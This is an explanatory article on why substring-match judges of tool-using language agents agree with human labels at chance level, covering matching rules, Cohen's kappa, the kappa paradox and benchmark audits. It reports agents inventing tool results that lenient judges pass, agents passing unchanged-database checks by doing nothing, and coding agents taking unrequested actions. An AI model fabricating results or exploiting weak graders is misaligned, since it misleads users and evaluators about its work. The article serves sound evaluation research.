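# Why substring-match judging of LLM agent outputs can agree with human labels no better than chance

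## Tool-using agents and judges that search for matching text

In substring-match judging, a program marks an AI agent's answer correct if it contains certain words or characters from a text stored with the task. Researchers use this method in benchmarks for language models that call tools (a weather service, a calendar, an online shop), because such benchmarks produce more answers than people can read. Gurram (2026), in *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents*, compared one such judge with human verdicts on 100 agent runs and found agreement at the level of chance.

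In one task about the weather in Mumbai, the stored answer is "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Suppose an agent never calls the weather tool, makes up a temperature, and writes, "The weather in Mumbai is 31 °C with light rain." The judge searches this response for words from the stored answer, finds "weather", and marks the response correct. It would also accept 12 °C or 50 °C, because the stored answer contains no temperature. Gurram reports real responses of this kind, from agents that had run no tool and passed because they mentioned the city or the event title in the stored answer.

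### The agent, its trace and the stored answer

Here, an agent is a language model that works in a loop. A program called the harness sends the model a question and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as a weather tool with the arguments "Mumbai" and a date. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer. The trace is the full record of one run, including every tool call and result and the final answer.

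A model can write a tool request and a final answer in the same response, before any tool has run. Gurram's harness gives priority to the final answer and ends the run, so the request never executes and the answer states whatever result the model predicted. This is one way an agent can produce a fabricated tool result, which is a result it attributes to a tool it never successfully ran. The trace of the Mumbai run would show that no weather call took place, but a judge that reads only the final answer doesn't use that information.

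A judge compares the agent's answer with a text called the reference. The reference often contains the task's gold value, which is the correct fact or result, such as "27 °C" for a weather question or an email address for a question about a customer. But a reference can also describe the task without giving the gold value. For example, "Weather analysis for Mumbai" doesn't say what the weather was.

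Gold values can be wrong too. Gurram audited the benchmark's task files and found that the stored gold value contradicted the question in 38% of the tasks that a program could verify. An agent that followed the question exactly would have failed a check against those values.

### Five ways to match text

"Substring matching" covers rules that differ a good deal in strictness. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites, defines two of the standard ones. Exact match requires the answer to be identical to the reference, while "must include" only requires the answer to contain it. *WebArena* uses "must include" mainly for key concepts and for unordered lists, as when an answer has to give both a name and an email address in any wording. The list version is worth treating as a separate rule because every item has to be present.

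Gurram's judge has two looser rules and accepts an answer that meets either one. An answer meets the first if its first 200 characters contain the first 20 characters of the reference. It meets the second if it contains at least one keyword from the reference, meaning a word of more than three characters.

The table shows the results of applying all five to the Mumbai answer, "The weather in Mumbai is 31 °C with light rain." The third column uses the descriptive reference. The fourth assumes that the benchmark instead stored a weather tool result of 27 °C and light rain. Capitalization does not affect the results.

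| Rule | Accepts the answer if | "Weather analysis for Mumbai" | "27 °C, light rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | it is identical with the reference | Reject | Reject |
| Reference contained | the whole reference occurs in it | Reject | Reject |
| All items contained | every item on a list occurs in it | Reject ("analysis" is missing) | Reject ("27 °C" is missing) |
| Any keyword contained | one word of more than three characters from the reference occurs in it | Accept ("weather", "Mumbai") | Accept ("light", "rain") |
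| Match near the start | the reference's first 20 characters occur in its first 200 | Reject | Reject |

The third column would be the same if the agent had correctly answered 27 °C instead of 31 °C. Four rules would reject both answers, so their rejection of the wrong one doesn't show that they can detect errors. The keyword rule would accept both. No rule could do better with that reference, because it doesn't mention temperature.

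In the fourth column, only the verdict of the rule that requires all items changes, from reject to accept. The rule that looks for the whole reference still rejects the answer because it has "with" where the reference has a comma, and the match near the start fails for the same reason. The keyword rule accepts the answer before and after the correction because it doesn't check the temperature; "27" is too short to count as a keyword. Separating the right answer from the wrong one required both a reference containing the gold value and a rule that required the answer to include it.

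The 20-character cut-off means the rule can accept an answer about the wrong city. "Weather analysis for" is exactly 20 characters long, so an answer that began "Weather analysis for Delhi" would satisfy the rule for the Mumbai task.

Careful implementations normalize both texts before comparing them. *TimeWarp* (2026), a recent benchmark for web agents, ignores differences in case, accents, spacing and Markdown formatting. It matches only at word boundaries, so "10" does not match inside "100". It handles numbers separately, reading "thirteen" as 13 and requiring equality unless the task allows a tolerance. It also has a rule for text that the answer must not contain. These steps remove accidental matches and misses, but they cannot supply a gold value that is missing from the reference.

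### Why benchmarks use these judges, and where

String comparison is attractive because it is free and instant, it always returns the same verdict on the same answer, and anyone can check that verdict by hand. Human review is much slower. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking 496 agent runs took 89 annotator-hours, or nearly 11 minutes a run. At that pace, the 2,300 traces in Gurram's original collection would take more than 400 hours, and each new model's runs would need their own review. LLM judges, which are language models prompted to decide whether an answer is correct, are much faster than people, but they need a model call for every verdict, and their verdicts on the same answer can differ between runs.

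Containment rules also suit the way agents write. An agent asked for a price tends to reply with a sentence, which exact match would fail because of the words around the number. The obvious fix is to search the sentence for the number.

A common use of text matching is to check that an agent told the user what the user needed to know. τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, includes such a check, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists the benchmark's scoring as substring matching plus state matching. State matching compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one a correct run should leave behind. The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), keeps both checks and adds others, including tests that a particular condition holds at the end,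 such as the customer's phone having service again. Its new telecom tasks use only these end-condition tests.

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports that a run in the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench passes only if it satisfies both the communication check and the database check. A text match therefore cannot make up for booking the wrong flight, although a missing match can still fail an agent that booked the right one. The database check offers less protection when the correct outcome is an unchanged database, because an agent can pass it by doing nothing. Sierra, the company behind the series, has since released τ³-Bench, which includes users' corrections to existing tasks.

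WebArena divides its 812 tasks differently. For tasks that ask for information, it scores the answer with a text rule or, if answers can take many forms, with a language model that decides whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. For tasks that ask the agent to reach a page or change something on a site, a program inspects the page or the underlying data. A containment rule therefore decides the whole score on some information tasks, with no check of the site's state. *WebChoreArena* (2025) adopted this protocol for more tedious web chores.

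Other evaluations have moved away from substring matching. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on an agent that operates computers, scored WebArena's text answers by a majority vote of five language-model judges. *WebArena Verified*, an audit of all 812 tasks, replaced substring matching with comparisons that depend on the type of value expected. The software release, ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*, also dropped the language-model judge.

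An earlier version of Gurram's paper said that most agent benchmarks rely on substring or keyword heuristics, which looks too strong. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined, only τ-bench and WebArena use substring matching, and both combine it with other checks. GAIA and Cybench extract a final answer from the agent's output and compare it with the stored one, which is stricter. The other six run software tests, inspect the final state of a system or compute a quality score. Gurram's rule requires only one shared word, so it is also much more lenient than WebArena's, which requires the whole reference or every listed item. Further evidence is needed to show that a finding about Gurram's rule applies to the stricter ones.

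### Reference, human label and true outcome

A judge's accuracy can be measured against three different standards, which are easy to confuse because they often agree.

A substring judge agrees with the reference text by construction, since all it does is match text. Vaghasiya and colleagues write a judge's verdict on a trace τ as E(τ), with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and an expert's verdict on the same trace as H(τ). Users of a benchmark assume that E(τ) = H(τ). But a substring judge compares only the final answer with the reference and ignores the tool calls and results in τ. If the difference between a good run and a bad one lies in the tool calls, the judge cannot detect it.

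Researchers usually test automatic judges against human labels, which are people's verdicts of correct or incorrect. How useful these labels are depends on what the people saw. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review complete traces, including tool results and changes to the database. Gurram's annotators compared the agent's final answer with the reference and accepted differences of wording as long as the core fact was right. A reference such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" contains no core fact to check. An annotator can see that the agent has given some weather for the right city, but can't tell from those two texts that the 31 °C is invented. Gurram makes the same point about the study's own labels, noting that people and programs that work from a descriptive reference can judge only whether an answer is consistent with the description.

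The true outcome is what happened in the tool environment and what the tools would have returned to a correct call. *WorkBench* (2024), a benchmark of office tasks, scores only the outcome, by comparing the final state of five simulated databases with the correct state. The agent may reach that state by any route, including one with a mistake that it later repairs. For questions that only ask for information, a judge can do the equivalent by running the correct tool call again and checking whether the agent's answer reports the result. This works when the tools are deterministic, as Gurram's simulated ones are. It is harder with a live weather service, which may return something different an hour later.

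Human reviewers can also use the true outcome. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a study of a smaller version of WebArena, reviewers rank the state of the environment first as evidence and the agent's own account of what it did last. The audit publishes the original automatic score next to the corrected one, so readers can see how much the correction changed. However, the reviewers re-examine only runs that the automatic judge failed, so wrong answers that the judge passed remain uncorrected.

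Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a τ²-Bench run in which a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost in total. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent answered $708. It had made all five expected tool calls, and the database ended in the expected state. The expert reviewers passed the run, but the benchmark failed it because the answer did not contain the string "1628", a total that included the flights the customer was cancelling.

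## What agreement no better than chance means

The $708 answer is a single case in which a benchmark's verdict differed from the reviewers'. To estimate how often this happens, researchers compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of answers. The share that match is the observed agreement. This share is hard to interpret on its own, because even two unrelated sets of verdicts will match on some answers by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement after correcting for those chance matches.

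### Observed agreement, expected agreement and kappa

Suppose that people and a substring judge each mark the same 100 answers, with these invented results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 26 | 12 | 38 |
| People reject | 42 | 20 | 62 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Both accept 26 answers and both reject 20, so the observed agreement is 46%.

To find the expected agreement, suppose the judge's 68 acceptances and 32 rejections were assigned to the 100 answers at random. The judge would be just as lenient, but its verdicts would be unrelated to the answers. Since people accept 38% of the answers, the chance that both accept a given answer would be 0.38 × 0.68, or 25.8%. The chance that both reject it would be 0.62 × 0.32, or 19.8%. The expected agreement is the sum, 45.7%.

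Kappa compares the two figures:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement on the expected agreement, so κ is 1 when every verdict matches and 0 when the observed agreement equals the expected agreement. In the example, κ = (0.4600 − 0.4568) / (1 − 0.4568), or about 0.006. The keyword judge had about a third of one match more with the human labels than its shuffled verdicts would have on average.

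If we treat one of the two raters as the truth, observed agreement is accuracy. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) points out that κ is then a chance-corrected accuracy, which weather forecasters call the Heidke skill score. A forecaster in a desert who predicts "no rain" every day is nearly always right but has a skill score of zero.

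### How kappa depends on right and wrong answers

Kappa is a single number, so seeing which answers the judge gets wrong requires splitting them by human label. In the example, the judge accepts 26 of the 38 answers that people call correct, a true positive rate (TPR) of 68.4%. It also accepts 42 of the 62 that people call incorrect, a false positive rate (FPR) of 67.7%. The judge's discrimination, J, is TPR minus FPR, here 0.7 percentage points.

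*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J for choosing between judges. The measure comes from medical testing, where it is known as Youden's J. It runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing gives 0. A clearly negative J means the judge tends to get things backwards, so reversing its verdicts would make it useful.

Kappa and J are closely related. Let p be the share of answers that are right according to the human labels, and q the share that the judge accepts. The judge's acceptances come partly from right answers and partly from wrong ones:

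q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

The judge agrees with people when it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one:

observed = p × TPR + (1 − p)(1 − FPR)

Shuffled verdicts would agree with people at this rate:

expected = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Subtracting the last line from the one before it gives

observed − expected = p(TPR − q) + (1 − p)(q − FPR)

The formula for q shows that TPR − q equals (1 − p)(TPR − FPR), and that q − FPR equals p(TPR − FPR). Both terms on the right are therefore equal to p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR), and

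observed − expected = 2p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR)

The denominator of κ, 1 − expected, simplifies to p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The result is

κ = 2p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

In the example, the numerator is 2 × 0.38 × 0.62 × 0.0068 = 0.0032 and the denominator is 0.5432, so the ratio is again 0.006.

*Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) gives an equivalent formula for kappa in terms of the four counts. Its numerator is twice the difference between the product of the two agreement counts and the product of the two disagreement counts. In the example, these products are 26 × 20 = 520 and 12 × 42 = 504, which nearly cancel.

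As long as the sample contains both right and wrong answers, p(1 − p) and the denominator are positive. Kappa is then zero exactly when TPR equals FPR, that is, when the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. It is positive when TPR is higher and negative when FPR is higher. The κ of −0.011 that Gurram measured for the substring judge therefore means the judge accepted answers at almost the same rate whether the annotators had called them correct or incorrect.

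### Why chance is not a fair coin

The agreement expected by chance depends on how many answers are right and how many the judge accepts. It is 50% only in special cases, such as when half the answers are right or the judge accepts half of them. The table compares the judge from the example with three ways of marking the same 100 answers without reading them. The coin's figures are averages over many repetitions.

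| Method | TPR | FPR | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in the example | 68.4% | 67.7% | 46% | 45.7% | 0.006 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | 62% | 62% | 0 |

The judge agrees with people less often than the coin does because it is too lenient. It accepts 68 answers and people accept only 38, so at least 30 verdicts must differ. Reversing the judge's verdicts would raise the observed agreement to 54%, but the expected agreement would rise to 54.3%, giving a κ of −0.007. The reversed judge would therefore be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

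A judge that accepts every answer accepts 100% of the right ones and 100% of the wrong ones, so its J and κ are zero. A judge that rejects every answer has the highest agreement in the table, 62%, only because 62% of the answers are wrong. On a benchmark where 90% of answers were right, accepting everything would give 90% agreement. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge works unless we also know the share of right answers.

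A substring judge can have a κ of zero even if its verdicts aren't random. They may depend strongly on a feature of the text, such as whether the answer mentions Mumbai, and κ will still be zero if that feature is equally common in right and wrong answers. A judge can also be useful on one group of tasks and misleading on another, with the two effects cancelling in the total. Calculating κ for each group would reveal this.

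### Low kappa when one class is rare

Kappa can also be low for a judge that discriminates well. This happens when nearly all the answers are right, or nearly all are wrong. Consider a hypothetical judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so that J is 0.90:

| Share of right answers | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 95% | 78.8% | 0.76 |
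| 99% | 95% | 93.2% | 0.26 |

The judge is equally good in every row. When 99% of the answers are right, however, a judge that accepts most answers will agree with people most of the time by chance, so it can do only slightly better than chance. Its mistakes on the many right answers then cancel most of that possible gain. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes the same effect in medicine, where two doctors can agree on almost every patient and still have a low κ because the disease is rare. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox.

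A rare class can bring κ close to zero, but κ stays positive if the judge accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Telling whether a low κ comes from a rare class or a poor judge therefore requires looking at TPR and FPR. The hypothetical judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% in every row. In the invented example, where neither class is rare, both rates are about 68% for the substring judge.

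Real cases are often a mixture. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, present a benchmark from Apple in which agents use tools to carry out requests involving images. A language model plays the user, and an LLM judge checks whether this simulated user behaved plausibly. One annotator labelled 100 runs for comparison:

| | Judge passes the user | Judge fails the user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
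| Annotator passes the user | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Annotator fails the user | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

The observed agreement is 77%, the agreement expected by chance is 73.2%, and κ is 0.142. Ma and colleagues attribute the low κ to the difficulty of detecting a rare class, since only ten runs had a faulty user.

The two rates support only part of that explanation. The judge passed 73 of the 90 good users (81%) and 6 of the 10 faulty ones (60%), so J is 0.21. κ equals J when the two classes are equally common, so a balanced sample with the same rates would have raised κ only from 0.14 to 0.21. Passing every user would have given higher agreement, at 90%. But ten faulty users are too few to measure the FPR well, and its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%.

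The same study also used a much better judge, which decides whether the agent completed its task. Three annotators labelled 100 runs and passed 44 by majority vote. The judge passed 32 of those 44 and only 2 of the other 56. It agreed with the majority vote on 86% of runs, which isn't far above the user judge's 77%, but its κ is 0.709.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower values. The benchmark tests whether coding agents do things nobody asked for, such as installing packages or repeating failed commands without making progress. Three annotators labelled 200 runs, and the study compared their majority labels with the verdicts of three LLM judges. The table gives observed agreement, with κ in brackets.

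| Judge | Reading the required files | Following instructions | Leaving the environment intact | Avoiding excessive resource use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 96.5% (0.85) | 72.0% (0.37) | 92.5% (−0.01) | 93.5% (−0.02) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% (0.08) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% (−0.01) | 70.5% (−0.03) | 74.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

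Do and colleagues attribute the negative values largely to the kappa paradox. Violations in the last two columns are rare, so the agreement expected by chance is close to 100%, and a few disagreements are enough to bring the observed agreement below that. They also read the judges' reasoning and found that most disagreements involved runs with very long logs.

This explains how 98% agreement can occur with a κ of −0.01, but it isn't evidence that the judges can detect violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels differed from the annotators' on 4 of the 200 runs. If it had correctly flagged even one violation, κ would have been above 0.3, so it must have missed all of them.

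Only one set of violation counts fits the three judges' figures, assuming that agreement and κ both refer to the majority labels on all 200 runs. By these counts, the annotators found one violation of environment integrity, which all three judges missed, and three cases of excessive resource use. Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed all three cases, while DeepSeek-V3.2 caught two but also flagged 103 of the 197 runs without excessive resource use. One to three violations are far too few to estimate how well a judge detects them.

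False alarms are easier to measure because nearly all the runs were clean. On the same counts, Gemini-3-Flash flagged 14 runs for environment integrity, and the annotators had cleared all 14. Do and colleagues chose this judge for the benchmark because it agreed best with people overall. Using it, they report environment violations in as many as 53% of runs for one combination of agent and task, but the validation sample does little to support that figure.

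Rare violations cannot explain the low values in the first two columns either. All three judges were compared with the same human labels for reading the required files, so the share of violations was the same for each, yet Gemini-3-Flash reached a κ of 0.85. The values of 0.08 and −0.01 must therefore come from the other two judges' verdicts.

The same check works when a study publishes only summary figures. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents follow required procedures, compares an LLM judge's verdicts on 1,917 traces with an automatic check that each answer is supported by its trace. They agree on 77.6%, but κ is 0.09, which the paper attributes to class imbalance. The automatic check accepts 20.9% of the answers and the LLM judge 6.4%. These three percentages imply that both accept about 2.5%. The automatic check accepts roughly 38% of the answers the LLM judge accepts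 and 20% of those it rejects. J is about 0.19, so κ would be low even with balanced classes.

J and κ can also rank two judges differently. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain a safety violation. The first judge detects 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the safe responses. The second detects 57% and wrongly flags 8%. J is higher for the first judge (0.61 against 0.49), but κ, calculated from the counts in their table, is higher for the second (0.42 against 0.38). Collot and colleagues prefer J because it determines how much of a real difference between two models remains in the models' measured scores. They also argue that correcting for chance agreement is unnecessary when the true labels are known.

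### Verbal labels and other coefficients

Many papers translate κ into words with a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| κ | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these boundaries were arbitrary, though they recommended the scale as a useful guide. The labels don't account for how common each class is, so the hypothetical judge with a J of 0.90 would be rated "almost perfect" on a balanced sample but only "fair" when 99% of the answers were right.

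Agreement between people scoring the same answers is a more meaningful standard. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 LLM judges on 1,994 answers that three annotators had scored. The average κ between two annotators was 0.801. They counted a judge as human-like if its κ with the annotators was within one standard deviation of the annotators' κ with each other, and 23 judges were.

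Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Fleiss' kappa, which *TRIAGE* describes as an extension of Cohen's, compares three or more. Researchers often use it to check whether human labels are consistent before comparing a judge with them. Fleiss' kappa was 0.782 for the three annotators of the agent runs in MM-ToolSandBox and 0.877 for Gurram's three. Gurram notes that such a value shows that the labels are consistent, not that they are correct.

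Other coefficients are meant to avoid the kappa paradox. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) always sets the expected agreement between two raters to 50%, so PABAK equals twice the observed agreement minus 1. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports both PABAK and Cohen's kappa for experts who reviewed 25 traces. Nearly all their labels were "correct", and Cohen's κ was only 0.067 although the experts agreed on 92.6% of the labels.

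Gwet's AC1 uses a different formula for expected agreement. With two classes, it averages the two raters' acceptance rates, multiplies that by their average rejection rate and doubles the result. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that this can never exceed 50%, so a rare class can't push the expected agreement close to 100%.

These coefficients are better suited to measuring how consistently two people apply a label than to finding out whether a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, as the next table shows. The table's last column is for a judge that passes all 100 simulated users in MM-ToolSandBox without looking at them.

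| Measure | Invented substring judge | MM-ToolSandBox user judge | Pass every user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 46% | 77% | 90% |
| J | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.01 | 0.16 | Undefined |
| PABAK | −0.08 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | −0.08 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

PABAK and AC1 are highest for the judge that does nothing. By Landis and Koch's labels, that judge's AC1 would count as "almost perfect" agreement, but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using those labels for AC1.

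The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two sets of verdicts written as ones and zeros. Delgado and Tibau prefer it to κ for comparing classifiers because they found cases in which the worse of two classifiers had the higher κ. With two classes, κ is never further from zero than the Matthews correlation. Whenever both are defined, they have the same sign and are zero for the same tables, so a result at chance level by κ is also at chance level by the Matthews correlation.

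## The experiment that found chance-level agreement

The κ of −0.011 comes from the third version of Gurram's paper, published in November 2026. In the first version, from April 2026, Gurram reported 0.049 for the same judge and concluded that substring matching is no better than chance at judging tool-using agents. For the third version, Gurram examined the stored references and found that they contained no answers, which changed the explanation for the near-zero agreement.

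### The simulated tools and the corrupted argument

The agents in the study used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Each tool was a small program that always returned the same result for the same arguments, so Gurram could work out, long after a run, what a correct call would have returned. In a check, the simulators reproduced all 10,396 tool results in the logs.

Thirteen models served as agents. The paper classes nine as proprietary, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The other four are small open-weight models. People labelled runs only from the nine classed as proprietary.

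The 100 labelled runs come from an experiment on how a single mistake spreads through an agent's work. Gurram's program replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong value that the tool would still accept. In the Mumbai task, for instance, it could change the city to Delhi, and the weather tool would return Delhi's weather with no error message. A careful agent could notice the mismatch, but Gurram found that agents rarely repeated the call with the correct value. The likely result is a fluent answer that gives Delhi's temperature as Mumbai's.

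A tool call can be corrupted only if the model makes one, and some models often made none. On runs of this type, GPT-4o always called a tool, GPT-4o-mini did so in 40% of runs and Gemini-2.0-Flash in 5%. The average over the nine models is 71%. Gurram spread the labelled runs across all nine, so perhaps 30 of the 100 contain no tool call. The wrong answers in the sample would then include values from corrupted calls and values that the model made up. An even spread would also mean about 11 runs per model, too few to calculate κ for any one of them.

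### From one annotator to three

Gurram, the paper's only author, and a second person each labelled the 100 runs without seeing the other's labels or any automatic verdict. Their guideline was to reject an answer if its key value was "wrong, missing, or unsupported". They agreed on 92 of the 100 runs (κ = 0.835).

The third version adds a third annotator and compares the judges with the majority verdict. An author who labels the data knows the study's aim, and a majority of three prevents one person's labeling habits from deciding the result. The three annotators applied the guideline in much the same way (Fleiss' kappa = 0.877).

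The earlier figures also reveal how many answers people accepted. Gurram had three LLM judges vote on each answer. People accepted 76% of the answers that won the vote and 25% of those that lost it, and the κ between the vote and the human labels was 0.432. Only one table for 100 runs fits all three numbers:

| | LLM vote accepts | LLM vote rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 19 | 19 | 38 |
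| People reject | 6 | 56 | 62 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Neither class is rare, so the kappa paradox can't explain a κ near zero on these labels. The table also shows that the LLM vote was strict, accepting only half of the answers people called right and about 10% of those they called wrong.

### The substring rule and its two wordings

The substring judge accepts an answer that passes either the match near the start or the keyword rule. The first and third versions of the paper both include the match near the start, but they word the keyword rule differently. In the first, any one reference word of more than three characters is enough, while the third refers to the first three words of the reference.

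The two wordings would give different verdicts on some answers. The first three words of "Weather analysis for Mumbai" are "Weather", "analysis" and "for". "It is 31 °C in Mumbai" contains none of these, so it fails under the second wording, but it passes under the first because it contains "Mumbai". "The weather in Delhi is 31 °C" passes under both, assuming one of the three words is enough. Anyone who wants to reproduce the figures should work from Gurram's released code rather than either description.

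Both wordings describe a lenient rule. Across the nine models, it accepted an average of 63% of the answers from runs of this type, ranging from 49% for GPT-4o-mini to 70.5% for DeepSeek-V3. People accepted 38% of the answers in their sample.

### The agreement figures

The table shows how well each kind of judge agreed with the human labels, with 95% confidence intervals for the substring judge. The last row gives the annotators' agreement with each other.

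| Judge | Before the third version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Substring judge | 0.049 [−0.122, 0.221] | −0.011 [−0.19, 0.17] |
| Other string metrics | | at most 0.32 |
| Individual LLM judges | 0.567 (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.27 to 0.54 (three judges) |
| Majority vote of three LLM judges | 0.432 | |
| Annotators with each other | 0.835 (two people, Cohen) | 0.877 (three people, Fleiss) |

Both intervals for the substring judge include zero. Their upper ends are about 0.2, so the data are hard to reconcile with good agreement between the judge and these annotators. The data don't establish that κ is exactly zero, because with 100 labels the interval extends about 0.17 on either side of the estimate. Distinguishing a true κ of 0.05 from zero would take roughly 1,200 labels.

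The drop in κ from 0.049 to −0.011 means little. Different labels for two or three answers can move κ by that much in a sample of this size, and the majority of three annotators won't have matched the earlier labels on every run.

The first version wrongly called the judge "worse than coin flips". A coin has an expected κ of zero, and the judge's κ of 0.049 is slightly higher. The phrase may come from raw agreement. The published κ and its interval fit a table in which the judge accepted 65 answers, 26 of which people had called right. The judge would then have agreed with people on 49% of the answers, while a fair coin would average 50%. But a judge that accepts 65% of answers when people accept 38% would agree with them on only 46.4% by chance. This judge's raw agreement is low because it is lenient, like the invented judge in the previous section. The third version's estimate is below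 zero, but its interval is far too wide to show that the judge does worse than chance.

Some of the substring judge's failure must come from its own rule, because the best of the other string metrics reached 0.32 with the same references and answers. The 0.32 is probably a little too high, since picking the best of several metrics on 100 answers favours one that scored well by chance.

In the third version, the best of the three LLM judges did better still, at 0.54, while the weakest, at 0.27, fell below the best string metric. The references gave the judges no correct values to look for, but the judges could presumably use other signs of a bad answer, such as an agent admitting that a tool failed, writing about the wrong city or leaving out the temperature. The annotators could use the same signs. Gurram describes the annotators' guideline as identical to the LLM judges' prompt, but the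 printed prompt is shorter. In it, the judges are asked whether the answer "substantively matches the reference", with no instruction to reject unsupported values.

### References that held no answers

The audit behind the third version covered 450 references. Of these, 265 were descriptions built from a template, like "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Another 91 restated the user's question, and the remaining 94 were empty. The 356 references with text contained no values beyond those already in the question.

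The Mumbai reference is therefore typical, and making the rule stricter would not help. A rule that required the whole reference would reject the correct answer "It is 27 °C in Mumbai" and accept the wrong answer "Weather analysis for Mumbai: 50 °C".

Tasks that ask the agent to do something are slightly different. If a user asks for a meeting called "Budget review" at three o'clock, the request already contains the values that should end up in the calendar, so a reference that repeats them is correct. But an agent can write "I have scheduled the Budget review for three o'clock" without creating the event, and only the calendar or the record of tool calls would show that the event is missing.

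In Python, as in most programming languages, an empty string counts as part of every other string. A containment rule without a special case for empty references would therefore accept every answer to the tasks that have them.

### From a general claim to a conditional one

The first version presented its result as a finding about substring evaluation of tool-using agents. In the third version, Gurram writes that comparing an answer with a reference text is "unreliable when the references describe the task rather than its answer". The evidence better supports this much narrower claim. The experiment used a rule that can accept an answer for sharing one word with the reference, and the references contained no gold values. It didn't test a rule that requires the gold value to appear in the answer, which is how WebArena and τ-bench use containment.

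The re-analysis also led Gurram to withdraw several claims. One was an estimate that a wrong argument leads to a wrong answer with a probability of about 0.62. Another was that a program for monitoring agents as they run reduced hallucinations in every model that called tools. The substring result isn't among the withdrawn claims, but anyone who cites it from the first version will miss the condition.

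The broader reading had already spread by August. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 of them, including the papers behind τ-bench, OSWorld, SWE-bench, GAIA and WebArena, reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban cites the κ of 0.049 as a direct measurement of the gap that such graders leave.

The survey shows that these benchmarks' papers didn't report how well their graders agree with people, but Gurram's figure can't substitute for the missing measurements because the benchmarks use different graders. SWE-bench runs software tests, OSWorld inspects the state of a computer, and GAIA compares an extracted answer with a stored one. Caban is more careful elsewhere in the paper, treating the accuracy of the final judging step as unknown for every benchmark in a model of how evaluation errors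 accumulate.

Vaghasiya and colleagues later audited four other benchmarks, all for tool calling, and found that the official verdict differed from the experts' on 92 of 496 runs, an agreement of 81.5%. This figure can't be converted into a κ without the share of right answers, and it combines several kinds of judge, including LLM judges. Text matching caused some of the 92 errors, but an error rate of 18.5% gives no reason to think that these benchmarks' verdicts are random.

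A judge can also agree closely with human labels when it knows the relevant values. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted false values in web search results. They gave an LLM judge both the correct and false values and asked it whether the agent had passed on the false one. On 200 runs, the judge's κ with the majority human label was 0.940. This was an easier question than Gurram's, and the judge was a language model rather than a string rule, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of giving the judge reference values. They do suggest that answers based on corrupted tool results aren't especially hard to judge when the judge knows what the tool should have returned.

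### Were the annotators right?

The annotators had the same uninformative references as the judges, so three annotators could agree closely and still all be wrong. Caban makes the same point about human raters who score conversations with unrealistic simulated users.

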